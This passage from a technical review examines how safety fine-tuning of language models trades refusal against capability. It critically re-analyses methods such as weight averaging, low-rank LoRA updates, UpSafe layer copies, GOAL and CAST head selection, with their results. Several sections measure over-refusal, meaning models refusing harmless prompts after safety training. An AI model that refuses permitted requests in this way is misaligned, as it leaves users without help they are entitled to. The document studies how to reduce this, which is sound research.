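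Protecting refusal raises a similar problem. When Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama 2 on ordinary instructions, the share of highly harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Freezing the safety units and the most important 6% of the shared units kept that share to 7.2%. Freezing the rest of the shared units too, which left less than a third of the network to train, kept it to 4.5%. Freezing hardly lowered the model's scores on ordinary tasks, so it was useful, but safety clearly depended on more than the small group of safety units. Ponkshe and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which freezing the parameters tied to safety wasn't enough to keep a model safe.

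Changes can also move to other layers. Zhu and colleagues penalised movement away from refusal in the layers they had located, but it sometimes reappeared in layers without the penalty, so they had to extend the penalty. Lee and colleagues found more generally that protecting the layers where refusal appears to be located doesn't stop later fine-tuning from disrupting it elsewhere in the network.

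This flexibility could help developers add safety to a model. If refusal doesn't have to sit in one place, safety training could put it where it does the least damage, which may not be where ordinary training puts it. To find the best place, researchers would have to train different parts of the network with the same data and a similar number of weights, then compare safety, over-refusal and general capability. Mapping where refusal sits in finished models can't identify that place. Experiments that apply LoRA only to middle layers come closer to this test, and so does the work of Cai and colleagues, who measure gradient conflict in each attention head before choosing which heads to train.

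## Experiments that treat layers differently or limit the rank of the update

Some of the oldest evidence that layers differ comes from a method that changes the network only after training has finished. When preference training makes a model forget, the developer still has the earlier weights, θ₀, and can mix them with the new ones, θ:

θ_mix = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

This keeps a fraction α of every change that training made. If training moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.5, setting α to 0.4 gives 1.2.

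Lin and colleagues compared this averaging with many other remedies for forgetting on OpenLLaMA-3B, including stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights or the outputs, and training low-rank corrections (LoRA). Each remedy has a setting that trades reward against forgetting, so they varied the setting and compared the resulting curves. Averaging had a better curve than nearly all the other remedies. It also did better on common-sense questions and translation than mixing pretraining text back into the training, even when there was four times as much of that text as preference data. It did not do better on reading comprehension.

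They recommend α = 0.2, which reduced forgetting without lowering the reward. If the formula applies as written, four fifths of the change from preference training was unnecessary for the reward.

### A separate ratio for each block of layers

Lin and colleagues explain averaging with a simple model of a classifier that relies on n features, each of which fails with probability p. One classifier might recognise a dog by its shape and another by its fur. An average of the two can use both features, so it is less likely to go wrong when one of them fails. In this model, accuracy rises with a number x. For each classifier alone,

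x = (1 − p)√n

and for the average of two classifiers that do the same task and share n₀ of their features,

x = √2(1 − p)n / √(n + n₀)

With n = 16 and p = 0.5, each classifier alone has x = 2. Averaging raises x to 2.83 if the classifiers share no features and to 2.31 if they share eight, but has no effect if they share all 16. It also has no effect if the two tasks have nothing in common, because features for one are then useless for the other.

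The lowest layers of a language model handle basic information such as word meanings, which matter for both translation and conversation, so Lin and colleagues expected averaging to help most there. They split the model's 26 layers into three blocks (1–8, 9–17 and 18–26) and averaged one block at a time. With each of three preference-training methods, averaging the lowest block improved both the reward and the scores on ordinary tasks.

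The experiment is good evidence that layers differ, but not that the theory correctly explains why. Averaging helps less when the two models share features. Because preference training started from the earlier model, the lowest layers of the two models probably rely on nearly the same features, so the formula could just as easily have predicted little benefit from averaging those layers.

Heterogeneous averaging gives each of the three blocks its own ratio. The developer fixes the average ratio and searches for the three ratios that make a set of about 2,000 high-reward answers as likely as possible. Adjusting only three numbers leaves little room for overfitting. When Lin and colleagues used six or nine blocks instead, the reward rose but reading comprehension fell. The resulting trade-off was slightly worse than with three blocks, but still better than with a single ratio.

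They report a consistent improvement over a single ratio but show it only as curves. The exact figures they give compare heterogeneous averaging with no averaging at all, on two models that other developers had trained with preferences. Zephyr-7B-β is based on Mistral-7B, and the other is based on Gemma:

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
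| With averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| With averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

These gains are at most 1.5 points, and a single ratio might have achieved much of them. Lin and colleagues didn't measure refusals, so their results are about forgetting, not over-refusal.

### Low-rank safety training of reasoning models

Averaging shrinks a change equally in every direction, whereas LoRA lets training change each matrix in only a few directions. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested whether this restriction protects reasoning during safety training. They used DirectRefusal, the dataset of fixed refusals that had almost halved a reasoning model's accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

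Xue and Mirzasoleiman first measured how many directions full fine-tuning uses. The singular values of the change in a weight matrix give the strength of the change in each direction, and the stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. If the singular values are 2, 1 and 1, the stable rank is (4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5, which is less than 3 because one direction is stronger than the others. For most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, the change from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. Earlier work suggested that refusal depends on one or a few directions, so they suspected that most of this change was unnecessary and was damaging the model's reasoning.

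The researchers trained three of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, based on Qwen 7B, Llama 8B and Qwen 14B. They ran full fine-tuning for five passes through the data and LoRA for ten, testing the model after each pass. LoRA adapted only the MLPs, with rank 1. They measured safety by using a moderation model to judge answers to 310 harmful requests and to a second, broader set. They measured general capability with competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and two coding tests.

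LoRA made all three models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their reasoning stayed close to its original level. The 14B model got slightly worse at coding and the 8B model at AIME, but the 7B model improved on every reasoning test.

This is a large improvement over full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning on a thousand near-identical refusals is a weak baseline. Xie and colleagues found that ten of these examples made a similar model much safer, so a shorter run might have done less damage. Averaging the fully trained model with the original would be another simple comparison. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) uses a stronger baseline. It compares LoRA on safety data alone with full fine-tuning, both on safety data alone and on a mixture with general instructions, and its results also favour LoRA.

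Over-refusal caused some of the accuracy loss from full fine-tuning. A popular coding test starts each answer for the model with a line announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that line, partly because it led the fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused. LoRA evidently avoided most refusals of ordinary coding problems, but the researchers didn't test jailbreaks or harmless requests that sound dangerous.

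### Which rank, which matrices and which layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the LoRA settings on the 14B model and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning that each setting reached over ten passes.

Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and close to the best on GPQA. This shows that a very small update is enough to teach refusal, but it is weaker evidence that higher ranks are worse, because changing the rank also changed how strongly the model trained. LoRA multiplies its update by a constant divided by the rank. The constant was 16 throughout, so the update was multiplied by 16 at rank 1 but only by 4 at rank 4.

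Adapting the attention matrices as well as the MLPs made little difference. Within the MLPs, adapting only the up-projection, which expands each word's numbers into a larger space, matched adapting all three matrices on most tests and did better on the coding tests. Adapting only the gate or only the down-projection, which shrinks the numbers back, did worse. The researchers didn't try adapting attention alone, so the results don't show whether it is a good place for safety training.

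For the comparison of layers, they adapted the up-projections in 16 of the model's 48 layers:

| Layers adapted | Trade-off between safety and reasoning |
|---|---|
| 5–20 | Noticeably worse than the middle layers |
| 17–32 | As good as all layers on AIME and GPQA, slightly worse on coding |
| 25–40 | Noticeably worse than the middle layers |
| All 48 | Best or equal best |

Training the middle layers alone adjusts only about 300,000 numbers in a model with 14 billion weights. The choice of layers clearly mattered, since the three blocks contain the same number of trainable weights. But restricting LoRA to the middle layers didn't improve the trade-off compared with using all of them. It made the update smaller with little loss in performance, which is useful, but if safety and reasoning conflicted mainly in the early and late layers, a developer would hope for a better trade-off from leaving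 those layers out. The up-projection result on coding is better evidence that training only part of the network can help.

The layer comparison is also coarse. The successful middle block shares layers 17–20 with the early block and layers 25–32, half of the late block, with the late one. Layers 17–24 may be the important ones, or the late block may have done badly because training layers 33–40 does harm. Testing narrower blocks that don't overlap would distinguish these explanations. The comparison covers one model, and AIME has only 30 problems, although the researchers sampled eight answers to each.

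They also tried to separate the safety update further from the original weights. After training a rank-4 update, they removed its component in the 64 strongest directions of each original matrix, then scaled up the rest to restore the lost safety. The best version improved scores on AIME and GPQA and slightly improved them on one coding test, but did slightly worse on the other. Either limiting the rank had already achieved most of the benefit, or the strongest directions of a matrix aren't the ones that matter most for reasoning. NSPO instead protects the directions that general tasks use, which is a more direct way of choosing what to leave unchanged.

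### Why a low rank might protect reasoning

To explain their results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a much simpler model, a single weight matrix W that learns a safety task after a base task such as reasoning. Each task has its own directions in the input. The safety data also contains a little noise in the other directions, so the safety loss has two parts:

loss = s² × (squared error in the safety directions) + σ² × (squared size of the weights in all other directions)

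Here s is the strength of the safety signal and σ is the much smaller strength of the noise. The second part appears because any weights in the other directions, which reasoning depends on, turn noise into error.

Full fine-tuning eventually reduces both parts to zero. The model learns the safety task perfectly, but the weights for reasoning are also erased, and the base loss rises to at least C, roughly the loss from always answering zero.

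LoRA can change only r directions. If the safety task needs r_ft of them, Δ = r − r_ft are left over, and training uses these to remove the largest of the base task's weights. The researchers prove that the resulting base loss is at most

C × Δ / (intrinsic dimension of the base task)

plus a negligible amount. The intrinsic dimension is the stable rank of the base task's weight matrix.

Suppose safety needs one direction and the base task's singular values are 2, 1 and 1, which gives an intrinsic dimension of 1.5. A rank-1 update has no spare direction, so it leaves the base task intact. At rank 2, the spare direction removes the largest singular value, which accounts for 4/6 of the sum of squares, so the base loss is 67% of C, equal to the bound of 1/1.5. If the base task instead has 100 equal singular values, its intrinsic dimension is 100, and one spare direction produces a base loss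 of only 1% of C. Even at rank 4, the three spare directions produce a loss of only 3%.

So a poorly chosen rank should damage a complicated ability less than it damages a simple one. In the researchers' simulations, no rank did well on both tasks when the base task had an intrinsic dimension of 1.2. A narrow range of ranks did well on both at 15.5, and a wide range did at 118.5.

The other condition is that the safety task must be simple. A rank-r update leaves a safety loss of at least

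C × (1 − r / (intrinsic dimension of the safety task))

so if refusing had an intrinsic dimension of 10, a rank-1 update would leave at least 90% of C. This might explain why Lin and colleagues needed a much higher rank. When they trained OpenLLaMA with LoRA in the MLPs alone, only rank 512 gave a reasonable reward, though rank 16 worked when they also adapted attention. Their reward covered general helpfulness as well as harmlessness, which is a much broader lesson than a fixed refusal.

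### Where the theory and LoRA fall short

The theory assumes that the model is linear and, more importantly, that the two tasks' directions are perpendicular. Ponkshe and colleagues found that safety is entangled with general learning, which casts doubt on the second assumption in real networks.

The result for full fine-tuning also applies only to the end of training. With s = 1, σ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the error on the safety task by 0.8 and the base task's weights by 0.99998. After 50 steps, less than 0.002% of the safety error remains, but the base task's weights have shrunk by only 0.1%. A developer who stopped there would have a model that was good at both tasks, without LoRA. Halving the base task's weights would take about 35,000 steps, so the theorem doesn't explain why a few passes through a small set of refusals can damage a real model's reasoning.

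Xue and Mirzasoleiman report a case where LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and performance, which they think supports the theory. They gave safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training, and tested it on three language-understanding tasks. They argue that LoRA failed because following instructions is simpler than reasoning and so has a lower intrinsic dimension. But they didn't measure the intrinsic dimension of either ability, and the model is also several times smaller than the other three, so its size could be the cause.

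A broader comparison gives the theory little support. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, used LoRA as a baseline for their own method on the same three DeepSeek models and on three ordinary assistants. They adapted every layer and made 30 passes through a version of STAR-1 that included 915 harmless requests. General capability is the average of tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding:

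| Model | Before | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (Qwen 7B) | 70.7 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek (Llama 8B) | 69.9 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek (Qwen 14B) | 85.8 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 63.3 |

The reasoning models lost an average of 2.0 points and the ordinary assistants 3.6, as the theory would predict, but the difference depends entirely on Llama 3.1 8B. LoRA also didn't reliably preserve reasoning here. The 14B DeepSeek model's coding score fell by more than 8 points, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman describe only a slight drop for the same model. The longer training, higher rank and different data could all have contributed, so LoRA alone isn't enough to avoid the loss.

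LoRA can also preserve a model's abilities because the training has too little effect. One LoRA run by Xie and colleagues left the main safety scores unchanged, and its learning rate was a fifth of the one Xue and Mirzasoleiman used. Reasoning scores are informative only if the training has made the model safer.

### Safety copies of three layers

UpSafe, the method that Sun, Yu and colleagues were testing, keeps the original weights and adds new ones beside them in a few layers:

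1. For each layer, train a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the layer's activations. Choose the three layers where it works best.
2. Make three copies of the MLP in each chosen layer. Add a router, a small matrix that scores the original MLP and its copies for each word and combines the outputs of the best two.
3. Train the copies and the router on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, with the original MLP switched off.
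4. Freeze all the MLPs and train only the router on harmful and harmless requests together, so that it learns to use the copies for harmful prompts and the original for harmless ones.

This resembles the approach of Shi and colleagues, who gave each task its own copies of layers and used a router to choose between them. A developer can also adjust the router after training with a "safety temperature" between 0 and 1. Raising it makes the router favour the copies more.

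The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentages, were:

| Training | Safety, average of four tests | Resisting jailbreaks | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 65.2 | 93.6 | 60.2 |
| LoRA on all layers | 84.3 | 77.6 | 90.8 | 53.1 |
| Copies, trained in one stage | 86.8 | 74.0 | 93.6 | 59.1 |
| UpSafe | 92.6 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 60.4 |

UpSafe did best on every measure here, but two details make the comparison less impressive. Although it changes only three layers, it trained about 1.6 billion weights, roughly 75 times as many as LoRA, and made the model 20% larger. The safety measure is also lenient, because an answer counted as safe unless the judge gave it the worst of five harm scores.

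UpSafe may preserve general capability slightly less well than the averages indicate. The same Llama model's score on GSM8K, which isn't part of the average, fell from 73.1% to 70.1% with UpSafe and to 70.3% with LoRA.

### Does it matter which three layers?

Sun, Yu and colleagues also tested the choice of layers directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B three times with the same data and the same number of new weights, changing only where the copies went:

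| Layers | Reason for choosing them | Safe answers to toxic prompts | Resisting jailbreaks | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 | Published "safety layers" | 69.8 | 76.0 | 90.0 |
| 13, 14, 15 | Another study of safety activations | 73.3 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
| 13, 17, 18 | UpSafe's classifiers | 79.7 | 90.8 | 94.0 |

This experiment is better evidence about location than the study of low-rank updates, because it holds the amount of training fixed, compares specific layers and measures over-refusal. The last choice of layers resisted 37 more of the 250 jailbreak prompts than the first, a difference far too large to be chance. It resisted only six more than layers 13–15, so those two choices may resist jailbreaks equally well.

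The worst layers to train were in the block whose MLPs transferred the most refusals in Zong and colleagues' weight-swapping experiments. This fits the warning from research on editing facts that the place where a behaviour appears to be located isn't necessarily the best place to change it.

The result may apply only to methods with a router. UpSafe's router has to detect harmful prompts from the information that reaches its layer, so it works best at layers where a classifier can also detect them. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't require detection within a single layer, so the best layers for it could be different.

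### Over-refusal after layer-selective training

After UpSafe, all but one of the six models, Llama 3.1 8B, were more likely to refuse harmless XSTest prompts. Qwen2.5-7B answered 96.4% of them before UpSafe and 82.0% afterwards, and the 7B DeepSeek model fell from 86.4% to 74.4%. UpSafe still did slightly better than LoRA on all six models.

Sun, Yu and colleagues also used two harder sets of harmless prompts, including the hard set from OR-Bench, and separated partial from full refusals:

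| Prompts | Training | Full compliance | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench hard set | None | 71.57% | 2.20% | 26.23% |
| | LoRA on all layers | 59.13% | 0.98% | 39.88% |
| | UpSafe | 60.19% | 9.70% | 30.11% |
| MORBench | None | 96.5% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| | LoRA on all layers | 87.6% | 0.2% | 12.2% |
| | UpSafe | 90.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On the OR-Bench prompts, UpSafe's rate of full compliance was only one point higher than LoRA's, a difference that could easily be chance. Its main advantage was that many of the full refusals became partial ones. Partial refusals had a median length of 2,227 characters, compared with 48 for full refusals, so they can be valuable. However, the researchers point out that a long reply isn't necessarily useful, and they didn't grade the partial refusals for helpfulness. UpSafe's rate of full compliance was still 11 points lower than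 the untrained model's.

Raising the safety temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the 8B DeepSeek model's resistance to jailbreaks from 70.4% to 86.4%, but reduced the share of XSTest prompts it answered from 82.8% to 79.2%. General capability hardly changed. The drop in answered prompts is fairly small relative to the safety gain, but there is still a trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

### Why correct examples can still teach over-refusal

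UpSafe trained its router on harmless requests, yet over-refusal still increased in most models. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason this can happen even when every training example is correct.

The researchers examined gradients in Llama 2 7B Chat. Harmful requests paired with refusals produced similar gradients, which added up along a few directions. The researchers then took harmless prompts that sound risky and computed two gradients for each, one for training the model to answer and one for training it to refuse. The gradients from harmful requests were more similar to the refusal gradients. Learning to refuse a question about killing a person therefore makes the model more likely to refuse one about killing a Python process.

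Let g_harm be the average gradient from the harmful requests, and let g_answer and g_refuse be the two gradients for the harmless prompt. A training step on the harmful requests changes the log-odds of refusing the harmless prompt, compared with answering it, by about

η × (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harm

If the dot product of g_harm with g_refuse is 0.8 and with g_answer is 0.2, the log-odds of refusal rise by 0.6η. Examples that teach the model to answer the harmless prompt lower these log-odds, but many harmful examples all raise them.

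The proposed method, GOAL, finds the main directions of the gradients for harmful prompts and removes them from the gradients for harmless prompts that sound risky. It leaves the gradients for harmful prompts unchanged. A second part of the loss trains the model to keep its activations for the two kinds of prompt apart. In Llama 2, these activations looked easy to separate in layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in later layers.

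GOAL trains only selected layers. At best, it improved on the next-best method at avoiding over-refusal by 14.03% in relative terms. If that method answered 70% of the harmless prompts, GOAL would answer about 80%. Safety also improved by up to 1.20% over the next-best method. Chen, Hao and colleagues chose the layers to save computation while still reducing over-refusal. GOAL combines this choice with other changes, so it isn't clear how much the choice of layers contributed to the improvement.

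### Freezing the weights that matter for reasoning

Instead of choosing where to train the network for safety, as in all of these methods, a developer can start by choosing what to protect from that training. Xie and colleagues describe one such method, RPSA, which freezes the weights most important for reasoning and trains the rest on safety data, but they didn't test it themselves.

RPSA identifies these weights with the diagonal of the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to each weight. Suppose a weight has gradients of 3 and −3 on two reasoning examples. Their average is zero, but their average square is 9, so small changes to this weight strongly affect the model's answers and RPSA would freeze it. A weight with gradients of 0.1 and −0.1 scores only 0.01 and would stay trainable.

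This method is similar to Li and Kim's approach of training only redundant units, but it selects individual weights rather than whole units. Unlike LoRA, it doesn't limit the rank of the update.

Squaring the gradients also discards their signs, so RPSA freezes an important weight even if increasing it would improve both safety and reasoning. To avoid this, a method would have to compare the safety gradient with the reasoning gradient.

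## Experiments that train only selected attention heads

Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST) compares the safety and utility gradients in each attention head before safety training begins. Cai and colleagues use this comparison to give each head a conflict score, then train only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores. They conclude that a small group of high-conflict heads causes most of the loss of general capability, and that freezing those heads avoids much of the loss without making the model less safe. In their experiments, training fewer heads had a large benefit, and choosing them by conflict score had a smaller, less reliable one.

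### How CAST scores a head

The score multiplies two numbers. One is the optimisation conflict, which measures how far the gradients in head h disagree:

O(h) = (1 − cos(g_safe, g_util)) / 2

It is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. The safety gradient comes from training the model to refuse 500 plainly harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests. The utility gradient comes from the correct answers to 500 MMLU questions, so utility here means general capability.

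The other number is the functional sensitivity, which measures how much the model's abilities depend on the head. Cai and colleagues switch the head off and record how much the MMLU accuracy changes, and how much the share of harmful prompts that the model handles safely changes. They convert each change into a rank between 0 and 1 among all the heads, H_gen for capability and H_safe for safety. Then

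S(h) = exp(H_gen − H_safe)

and the conflict score is C(h) = O(h) · S(h). For two made-up heads, the calculation goes as follows:

| | Cosine | O | H_gen | H_safe | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | −0.4 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.28 |
| Head B | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

CAST would train head B but freeze head A, because head A matters a lot for MMLU and little for safety, and its gradients conflict.

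The cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the gradients, but the effect of a training step does. Suppose one head has a cosine of −0.8 and two gradients of length 0.1, so the dot product is −0.008. Another has a cosine of −0.1 and gradients of length 2 and 3, so the dot product is −0.6. A safety step would raise the utility loss 75 times as much through the second head, yet O is 0.9 for the first and only 0.55 for the second. Cai and colleagues chose the cosine because gradient sizes vary between layers, and they rely on S to account for a head's importance. S is a rough substitute because it is measured by switching the head off, which is a much bigger change than training it a little.

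The published figures for S also don't quite fit the formula. If both ranks run evenly from 0 to 1, their difference should average zero, and about half the heads should have an S below 1. But when Cai and colleagues sorted Llama's heads into quarters by S, the quarters averaged 1.13, 1.45, 1.86 and 2.38, so even the lowest was above 1. These are almost exactly the quarter averages of eˣ when x is a single rank running evenly from 0 to 1. The researchers may have ranked the difference again before taking the exponential, which would give the gradients more influence on the final score. Anyone reimplementing the method should check whether they did.

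### Where the conflict is

High-conflict heads cluster in the middle-to-deep layers, roughly 10 to 25, but heads in the same layer can have very different conflict scores. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to choose individual heads instead of whole layers, though they didn't train whole layers for comparison, so their results don't show how much choosing individual heads helps. The exact locations of high-conflict heads differ between models, so each model needs its own diagnosis.

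The gradients disagree fairly mildly. In the quarter of Llama's heads with the most opposed gradients, O averaged 0.63 (a cosine of −0.26). In the quarter with the best agreement, it averaged 0.33 (a cosine of 0.34). Qwen's cosines had a narrower range, from −0.14 to 0.18. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), on reinforcement learning in several subjects at once, also found that conflict was concentrated in certain attention and MLP modules, but its cosines were so small that it treats the pattern only as a hint about where the interference is.

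### Training one quarter of the heads

Cai and colleagues sorted the heads by conflict score and divided them into four equal groups. They then trained one group at a time with the same data and number of steps, so that only the choice of heads differed. They ran this experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

The experiments used LoRA with rank 32 to train only the query matrices, which determine what each head looks for. Several heads in these models share the same key and value matrices, so training the query matrices makes it easier to attribute an effect to one head. The training data were 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half harmful and half harmless, and half of each kind resembled jailbreaks. The main results are averages of three runs with different random seeds.

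General capability is the average score on MMLU, CSQA (common sense), GSM8K (mathematics) and MATH (mathematics). Safety is the share of responses that a classifier judges safe, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts. "All heads" means applying LoRA to every query matrix, not training every weight in the model.

| Heads trained | Llama capability | Llama safety | Qwen capability | Qwen safety | Mistral capability | Mistral safety |
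|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.10 | 67.22 | 76.89 | 57.33 | 35.47 | 50.11 |
| All heads | 36.78 | 90.61 | 49.91 | 88.67 | 26.07 | 73.03 |
| Random quarter | 57.81 | 94.43 | 70.47 | 78.56 | 30.86 | 66.07 |
| High-conflict quarter | 56.02 | 91.79 | 54.83 | 77.32 | 19.27 | 70.22 |
| Low-conflict quarter | 61.34 | 92.62 | 73.29 | 81.50 | 32.54 | 65.14 |

In all three models, training the low-conflict quarter preserved more capability than any other kind of training in the table. Cai and colleagues say it also matched or exceeded the safety of training all the heads, but this is true only of Llama. Safety was 7 points lower than with all the heads trained on Qwen, and 8 points lower on Mistral.

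To compare the results, they divide the capability lost by the safety gained, and call this the utility cost ratio:

(capability before − capability after) / (safety after − safety before)

A negative result counts as zero. Training only the low-conflict quarter of Llama's heads gave a ratio of (66.10 − 61.34) / (92.62 − 67.22), or 0.19, which means capability fell by about a fifth of a point for each point gained in safety. Training all the heads lowered capability by 1.25 points for each point gained in safety.

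The ratio is useful, but it doesn't measure how safe the model became. On Qwen, it is 0.15 when only the low-conflict quarter of heads is trained and 0.86 when all heads are trained. Yet the low-conflict model still gave unsafe answers to 18.5% of the harmful prompts on average, compared with 11.3% for the model with all heads trained. A developer who needs the lower rate would have to train longer or train more heads, and the experiments don't show how much capability the model would then lose.

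### How much comes from choosing the heads?

On Llama, training only the low-conflict quarter of the heads scored 24.6 points higher on capability than training all of them, and training a random quarter scored 21.0 points higher. So about 86% of the recovered capability came from training fewer heads, regardless of which ones. The figure is 88% on Qwen and 74% on Mistral. On Qwen, training the low-conflict quarter beat training a random quarter on both capability and safety. On Llama and Mistral, it gave higher capability but slightly lower safety.

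On Llama, even training only the quarter of heads with the highest conflict gave 19 points more capability and slightly more safety than training all the heads. If these heads caused most of the damage, training them alone should have caused most of the loss in capability.

Cai and colleagues also varied the number of heads on Llama, which allows a more direct test of skipping the high-conflict ones:

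| Heads trained | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.78 | 90.61 |
| All except the high-conflict quarter | 55.97 | 95.07 |
| All except the low-conflict quarter | 57.83 | 94.73 |

Freezing the high-conflict quarter of heads recovered 19 points of capability, while freezing the low-conflict quarter recovered 21. The 2-point difference could be chance, because each result probably comes from a single run. Every mathematics score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 500, as a single run would produce. Still, the results don't support the idea that training should avoid the high-conflict heads in particular.

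Cai and colleagues think the sharp drop at 100% shows that updating all the heads causes the worst conflict. A simpler explanation is that this run overtrained the model. It used the same learning rate as the others, and every Llama run that trained only some of the heads produced a safer and more capable model. A lower learning rate or fewer steps might have given a much better result with all the heads. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones might have done so too, since Lin and colleagues found that they could undo most of the change from preference training without lowering the model's reward.

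### Does the score predict the loss?

Cai and colleagues report correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between conflict score and utility cost ratio. Each correlation is calculated from only four points, one for each quarter of the heads. With four points, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation of at least 0.73, positive or negative, about 27% of the time, and at least 0.95 about 5% of the time.

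The evidence is stronger for MMLU alone. In all three models, the four quarters were in exactly the predicted order of MMLU points lost per point of safety. A random order would match the prediction 1 time in 24, so three matches are very unlikely to be luck. But MMLU is also the test used to calculate the scores.

The choice of calibration data matters a great deal. The table shows average capability after training each quarter, with three sets of calibration questions:

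| Calibration | Model | Highest conflict | Second | Third | Lowest conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from MMLU | Llama | 56.02 | 57.27 | 58.71 | 61.34 |
| | Qwen | 54.83 | 52.95 | 53.90 | 73.29 |
| | Mistral | 19.27 | 27.76 | 31.22 | 32.54 |
| 100 from MMLU | Llama | 55.61 | 57.94 | 59.05 | 63.18 |
| | Qwen | 73.89 | 64.94 | 72.73 | 74.71 |
| 100 from GSM8K | Llama | 59.42 | 58.42 | 62.05 | 54.71 |
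| | Qwen | 73.05 | 76.00 | 61.19 | 72.56 |

On 500 MMLU questions, training the low-conflict quarter of the heads always gave the best score, but the claim that a small group of heads does the damage fits only Mistral well. Training Mistral's high-conflict quarter alone lowered its score by 16 points, more than training all the heads did. On Llama, the loss rose gradually from 5 points to 10 across the four quarters. On Qwen, training each of three quarters lowered the score by 22 to 24 points, so Qwen is more accurately described as having one quarter that is safe to train than a few heads to avoid.

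Cai and colleagues consider the diagnosis reliable with only 100 MMLU questions. It worked well on Llama, but on Qwen, training the high-conflict quarter of heads left the model only 0.8 points less capable than training the low-conflict quarter, and much safer (84.64 compared with 75.80). The utility cost ratios were about 0.11 for the high-conflict quarter and 0.12 for the low-conflict quarter, so the two were practically equal by the researchers' own measure.

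With GSM8K as the calibration data, the low-conflict quarter of heads was the worst choice to train on Llama. Cai and colleagues attribute this to measuring sensitivity by switching off one head at a time. Solving a mathematics problem takes many steps, and other heads can often compensate for the missing one. An important head can therefore look unimportant and get a low conflict score, even though training it disrupts the reasoning. They suggest that the best heads to train for such tasks have intermediate scores.

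This explanation is plausible, but it makes the method harder to use. The best quarter was the third on Llama and the second on Qwen, so a developer would have to train several groups to find the best one, and the method is supposed to make that trial and error unnecessary.

### Is the second half of the score worth computing?

Gradient conflict alone predicted the losses less consistently than the combined score. Its correlation with the MMLU cost ratio on Llama was even slightly negative, at −0.13, whereas the combined score's was 0.99. Sensitivity alone failed in the same way on Qwen. But a developer cares mostly about the heads that the method selects, and there the gradients did about as well:

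| Low-scoring quarter chosen by | Llama capability | Llama safety | Qwen capability | Qwen safety | Mistral capability | Mistral safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 61.34 | 92.62 | 73.29 | 81.50 | 32.54 | 65.14 |
| Gradients only | 60.48 | 94.50 | 73.84 | 76.35 | 33.06 | 68.03 |

On Mistral, selecting heads by gradients alone gave better safety and capability than the combined score. On Qwen, the combined score raised safety by 5 points but lowered capability by half a point, and on Llama it raised capability by about a point but lowered safety by two.

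Measuring sensitivity also takes the most computation. With 100 examples, testing one head takes about 7 seconds for capability and a minute for safety on an H800, a high-end data-centre chip. Llama has 1,024 heads, so testing them all would take about 19 hours on one chip, or around four days with 500 examples if the time grows in proportion. Cai and colleagues point out that this only has to be done once and say that it takes less computation than searching for good heads by repeated training. Choosing a random quarter of the heads requires no testing, though, and provides most of the benefit.

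### Combining CAST with PCGrad

PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other objective, so it is a stronger whole-model baseline than ordinary safety training. Cai and colleagues used the same MMLU questions for its utility gradient:

| Heads trained with PCGrad | Llama capability | Llama safety | Qwen capability | Qwen safety | Mistral capability | Mistral safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
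| All heads | 59.71 | 89.76 | 74.14 | 77.04 | 38.59 | 58.94 |
| Random quarter | 60.21 | 89.82 | 57.72 | 74.63 | 35.76 | 65.86 |
| High-conflict quarter | 61.99 | 91.40 | 55.66 | 77.29 | 34.91 | 68.55 |
| Low-conflict quarter | 64.80 | 89.65 | 74.17 | 80.38 | 36.52 | 65.37 |

Applying PCGrad to all heads recovered 23 of the 29 points that Llama had lost, with almost no reduction in safety. Much of the loss was therefore avoidable without selecting particular heads.

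The comparison is also the best evidence that choosing heads helps. On Llama, training only the low-conflict quarter of heads scored 5 points higher on capability than training all heads, with practically the same safety. On Qwen, it scored 3 points higher on safety with the same capability. It also clearly beat training a random quarter on Llama and Qwen, though the difference on Mistral was small.

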